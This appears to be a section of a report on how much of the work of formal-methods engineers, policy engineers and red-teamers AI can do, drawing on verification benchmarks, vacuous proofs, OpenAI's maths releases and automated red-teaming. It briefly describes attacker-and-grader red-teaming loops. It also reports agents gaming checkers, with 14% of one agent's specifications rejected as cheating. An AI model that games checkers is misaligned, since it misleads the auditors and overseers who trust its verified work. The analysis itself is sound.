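The estimate of 3 to 153 auditors assumed that people would do all the work, but AI can already do some of it. The table sorts the main tasks of the three roles by how well AI handled them in 2025 and 2026.

| Role | AI does well | AI does, but people need to check | AI does badly, or nobody has shown it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal-methods engineer | Proving that a short program meets a given specification | Proofs about whole code repositories; drafting specifications | Working out what old software is meant to do |
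| Policy engineer | Finding the passages of a law that contain duties | Filling in each rule's conditions and exceptions | Choosing an interpretation when the law is unclear |
| Red-teamer | Repeating and varying known attacks | Grading harmful answers; finding new security flaws | Deciding which harms are worth testing for |

The evidence on how far AI can do this work is best for proofs, because a proof assistant can check an AI system's answer. No program can check a legal interpretation or a red-team finding in the same way.

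### Proofs about short programs

Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that they give to different AI systems. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, September 2025) introduced one with 12,504 specifications. For each, a language model had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a language whose automated solver does much of the proving. It was 44% in Verus, a similar tool for the programming language Rust, and 27% in Lean.

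*VeriContest* (May 2026), a benchmark of programming-contest problems in Rust, tests each step separately. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 98% of the problems and an acceptable specification for 57%. When given both the code and the specification, it proved 14% of the programs correct. It completed all three steps for 7% of the problems.

Five months later, the company Asymptotic proved all 1,007 programs in the collection, as Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*. Asymptotic's software translates each program into Lean and turns its specification into one or more theorems. An AI agent then writes a proof, submits it, reads the errors and tries again, up to 40 times. The agent can't change the code or the theorems, and the software rejects any proof with a missing step.

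One of the programs reverses the digits of a number, so that 123 becomes 321, by moving digits one at a time from the old number to the new one. To prove it correct, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had to find an invariant, as the seL4 team did by hand. The invariant it found was that finishing the reversal from any intermediate stage would always give the right answer. The proof has about 150 lines and took about two minutes. The median proof in the run cost $1.20.

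The rise from 14% to 100% exaggerates the progress, because GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof in Verus while Opus 5.5 could retry in Lean. Asymptotic was also testing its own product. It checked 658 of the translated specifications against test cases but only sampled some of the rest, so 138 apparently were not checked individually. Even so, the models have clearly improved. In a smaller trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of the theorems it attempted, while its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every setting but the lowest, for about a dollar or less each.

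### Larger programs

Contest programs are short, while the parts of an operating system or a sandbox depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 code repositories adapted from real projects. An agent had 90 minutes to write the missing code in Lean and prove that the code met every specification. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, proved 87% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories. Where it failed, the proofs often depended on a few shared invariants that it had not found.

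OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which would probably complete more repositories. But in five of the successful cases, an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to prove correct. Someone who knows how the program will be used has to decide whether the slower version is acceptable.

Researchers at Amazon Web Services and Case Western Reserve University built a system that can divide one proof among hundreds of agents (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*). It solved nearly every problem in several older benchmarks, so the researchers generated harder statements about Rust programs. The system proved 1,054 of 2,000, with 30 minutes for each. Some of the other 946 are probably false, because the method deliberately generates some false statements.

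Even these tests may be easier than ordinary engineering. *SeVerus* (2026) argues that an existing Rust benchmark doesn't fully reproduce a real project, where the supporting definitions and smaller proofs an agent needs may not exist yet. It proposes a new benchmark, based on six open-source projects, to test how much these definitions and proofs help.

### Proofs that establish very little

A proof can be correct and still establish almost nothing about whether the program works. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 solve 164 programming exercises ten times each in Dafny, using an earlier team's method. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no formal claim about their results, and only 1.9% had a proof tied to a definition in the specification.

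This doesn't show that the other 98% were wrong, or even that all their proofs were empty, since a program can state a useful claim without referring to a separate definition. The earlier team's example prompt also contained no such claims, so the model was following its instructions. But a 99.1% verification rate doesn't mean that 99.1% of the programs were correct.

A program can be proven to meet its specification and still be wrong if the specification is too weak. For example, if the task is to return the largest number in a list but the specification requires only that the answer is not negative, a proof assistant will accept a proof that a program that always returns 0 is correct, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7. Vempaty and colleagues' system rejects programs whose proofs aren't tied to the specification, yet on two sets of problems, 11% and 15% of its verified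 programs still failed hidden tests.

### OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts

Mathematics offers a larger example of what a machine-checked proof can settle. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten new results on long-open problems and published complete Lean proofs for each, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

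The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also affected the other two. It revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Lean is very good at catching this kind of error. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

Lean could not help readers decide which results to care about. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one of the 30 had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some papers were also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not make sense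 of the paper on one of his favourite problems.

A Lean proof may not match the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the flow of fluids, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the written solution and the Lean proof did not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs. A company that published a readable safety argument alongside a machine-checked one could have the same mismatch, so an auditor would need to compare them.

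### Has Kleppmann's prediction come true?

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. He argued that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. He expected AI to make proofs far cheaper and also more necessary, because people could not review all the code that AI writes. He thought a model's tendency to make things up would matter little here, since the proof checker would reject a bad proof and the model could try again.

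At the time, specialists still had to guide the models, and he expected full automation within a few years. For short programs with a good specification, that took less than a year, but the rest of his prediction has not come true yet. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* describes proofs as newly abundant but verified systems as still "rare, expensive, and mostly isolated from one another". Galois sells verification, so it has a reason to describe a large unmet need, but its explanation is specific. Researchers have written dozens of incompatible mathematical descriptions of the C programming language alone. A proof about a program may use a different description from a proof about its compiler, and someone has to connect the two proofs before they establish anything about the finished product.

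Kleppmann expected culture and specifications to be the lasting obstacles. He thought AI could help write specifications, and that writing one was much easier than writing a proof by hand. Others disagree about how hard specifications are to write.

### Are specifications the hard part?

According to Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, verifying a widely used compiler would be enormously expensive, but engineers know what a compiler should do. Nobody can say precisely what a web browser should do, so even a team with unlimited money would not know what to prove. Galois spent several years trying to specify the PDF format, which has an official standard and many working readers. But many real PDF files break the standard, and each PDF reader repairs them in its own way. The finished specification matched neither what the readers do nor what everyone agreed they should do.

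Customers often can't settle such questions either. The essay describes customers who offered two slides as a specification, or 7,000 pages of requirements. When engineers found that a system behaved differently from its documents, the customer might reply that the difference didn't matter, or that the rule had changed six months earlier. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* agrees with the essay and doubts that AI can recover knowledge nobody wrote down.

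In the comments on that post, two people replied that engineers can avoid much of the problem by choosing a better boundary. One of them, Chlipala, argued that a proof about a whole system exposes mistakes in the specifications of its parts, so people would only have to get the outermost specification right. Suppose the specification of the part that starts new programs in a sandbox doesn't mention that they inherit open file handles. The proof that nothing can write outside the sandbox would then fail, and an engineer would find the omission.

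The other commenter gave the sandbox as an easy example, since its main rule fits in a sentence. The engineer would only need to prove that a few changes to Linux enforce the rule, without specifying all of Linux. The commenter accepted that the rule is useless alone, because a computer that does nothing also obeys it, so the engineer would also have to show that the changed system still behaves like Linux on almost all inputs. A proof that covered the hardware would need a full machine-readable model of a real processor, which the commenter said no company had released.

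Both sides seem right, but about different software. An AI developer can design its own sandbox and cares most about one property, so a good boundary removes most of the difficulty. The developer still needs some judgement, as the printing service that could write files outside the sandbox showed. A hospital that wants to secure a twenty-year-old records system can't state its needs in a sentence. Its staff depend on behaviour that nobody has documented, and a requirement to "keep doing what the old system does" would also preserve its flaws.

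AI may still take over more of this work. GPT-5.5 scored 57% on specifications, so models could often turn a clear description into a formal one by May 2026, but the test used contest problems, which come with clear descriptions. Experts also make mistakes. Ye and colleagues found errors in their own benchmark that manual review had missed. A better test would give AI agents and engineers the same old program and its documents, then ask the people who run the program to judge both specifications without knowing who wrote which.

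### Testing models

In automated red-teaming, one model writes an attack, the target answers, and a second model grades the answer. The first model uses the grade to revise its attack, and the cycle can run thousands of times. This suits the repetitive part of the job, since finding a rare failure can take hundreds of attempts that a person would otherwise have to type. Automation could also reduce people's exposure to disturbing material.

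Human red-teamers are more useful than automated ones where nobody has yet defined the failure. An automated attacker searches for outputs that its grader scores highly, so it will probably not report cruel replies to bereaved users if nobody thought to include them in the grading criteria. The grader can also misjudge answers that need a subject expert to assess. Attack success rates would not show which kind of team is better, because human and automated teams rarely count attempts in the same way. It makes sense for people to choose the harms and examine strange results while software tries variations of each attack.

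AI agents can also find attacks that nobody suggested to them, as they did at Hugging Face. But several automated teams may find the same attacks. The funding post repeats a third-hand report that when one group finds a new software flaw, a dozen others find it within a day or two, because they use the same models in similar ways. If that is typical, an auditor who runs the same model as the developer will find little that the developer hasn't.

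Results are also mixed for AI-assisted fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of unusual inputs. One commenter on the post wrote that the organisation Forall R&D had investigated an idea, apparently this one, and got a negative result. The post's author replied that another researcher had had some success.

Anthropic's August 2026 study compared automated researchers with 28 human researchers. It is only indirect evidence about red-teaming, because doing research is a different job from searching a product for flaws. The human sample is also too small to represent the range of skill among specialists.

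### Turning rules into code

The division of labour is similar for policy engineers. Policy-to-Tests could find most of the passages that contained rules, but the details it extracted often differed from the human versions. A model can quickly write code to check a reporting deadline, but the code might never report a missed deadline, like the program that always returns 0. Such code would pass every test in which the company reports on time, so the engineer's test cases have to include late reports.

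### Could cheaper work create more jobs?

If AI does part of a specialist's work, employers may want fewer specialists, or they may want more because the lower price brings in many new customers. Suppose verifying a small piece of software takes 1,000 hours of expert time, 900 for the proof and 100 for the specification and review. If ten companies a year pay for this, experts have 10,000 hours of work a year.

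| | Projects a year | Expert hours per project | Total expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| AI writes proofs, same customers | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| AI writes proofs, many new customers | 150 | 100 | 15,000 |

In this example, demand for experts rises only if the number of projects grows more than tenfold. That could happen if Kleppmann is right that cost has kept most companies away. Galois is less sure. It expects that once proofs are cheap, engineers will quickly verify compilers and other easily specified software, and then get stuck. Demand would also fall if AI learned to do most of the remaining 100 hours.

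Demand for red-teaming may be stronger, since AI also makes attacks easier. A developer that could once rely on a week of testing before release may need to test its model continually because attackers are continually probing it.

### How would beginners learn?

The 900 hours that AI takes over in this example include much of the work that beginners would have done. A doctoral student learns to recognise a good invariant partly by working through proofs with bad ones. A junior red-teamer learns how a model fails by trying hundreds of prompts, and a junior policy engineer learns to read statutes by extracting rules from them. The remaining 100 hours need judgement, so employers would want even more of the senior people who are already the hardest to find, and would have less reason to train their replacements.

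AI could also help beginners learn faster by explaining a failed proof at once, when a supervisor might take a week to reply. But someone who accepts every AI repair without understanding it may never learn to spot an empty specification. Employers could teach this skill through exercises, for example by giving trainees a verified program whose specification is too weak and asking them to write a wrong program that also satisfies it. They could also have trainees do some proofs and attacks without AI, and count the extra time as training. Nobody seems to have tested either approach on these three roles.

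### What is left for people

AI can check a list of harms or properties, but an organisation has to decide what goes on the list and what it can leave out. A hospital might care more about keeping its records available during an attack than about keeping them secret. These choices depend on whose interests should come first, which can't be settled by a proof.

People also have to judge whether a result matters. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. OpenAI has kept the 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with them, according to Hindustan Times. The committee wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. An auditor with 700 automated findings about a model would similarly have to sort through them, and might find that only three matter.

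Finally, someone has to be accountable for the verdict. A regulator can question an auditor, ask for the working notes and bar the auditor for carelessness, but it can't do any of this to a language model. The auditor would also have to explain why anyone should trust the model, especially if it came from the company under review. AI agents sometimes try to satisfy a checker without doing the work. In Ye and colleagues' trial, the grader rejected 14% of the best agent's unfinished specifications as cheating. An auditor who signs a report based on AI-written proofs should therefore at least have read the specifications and know what the checker would reject.
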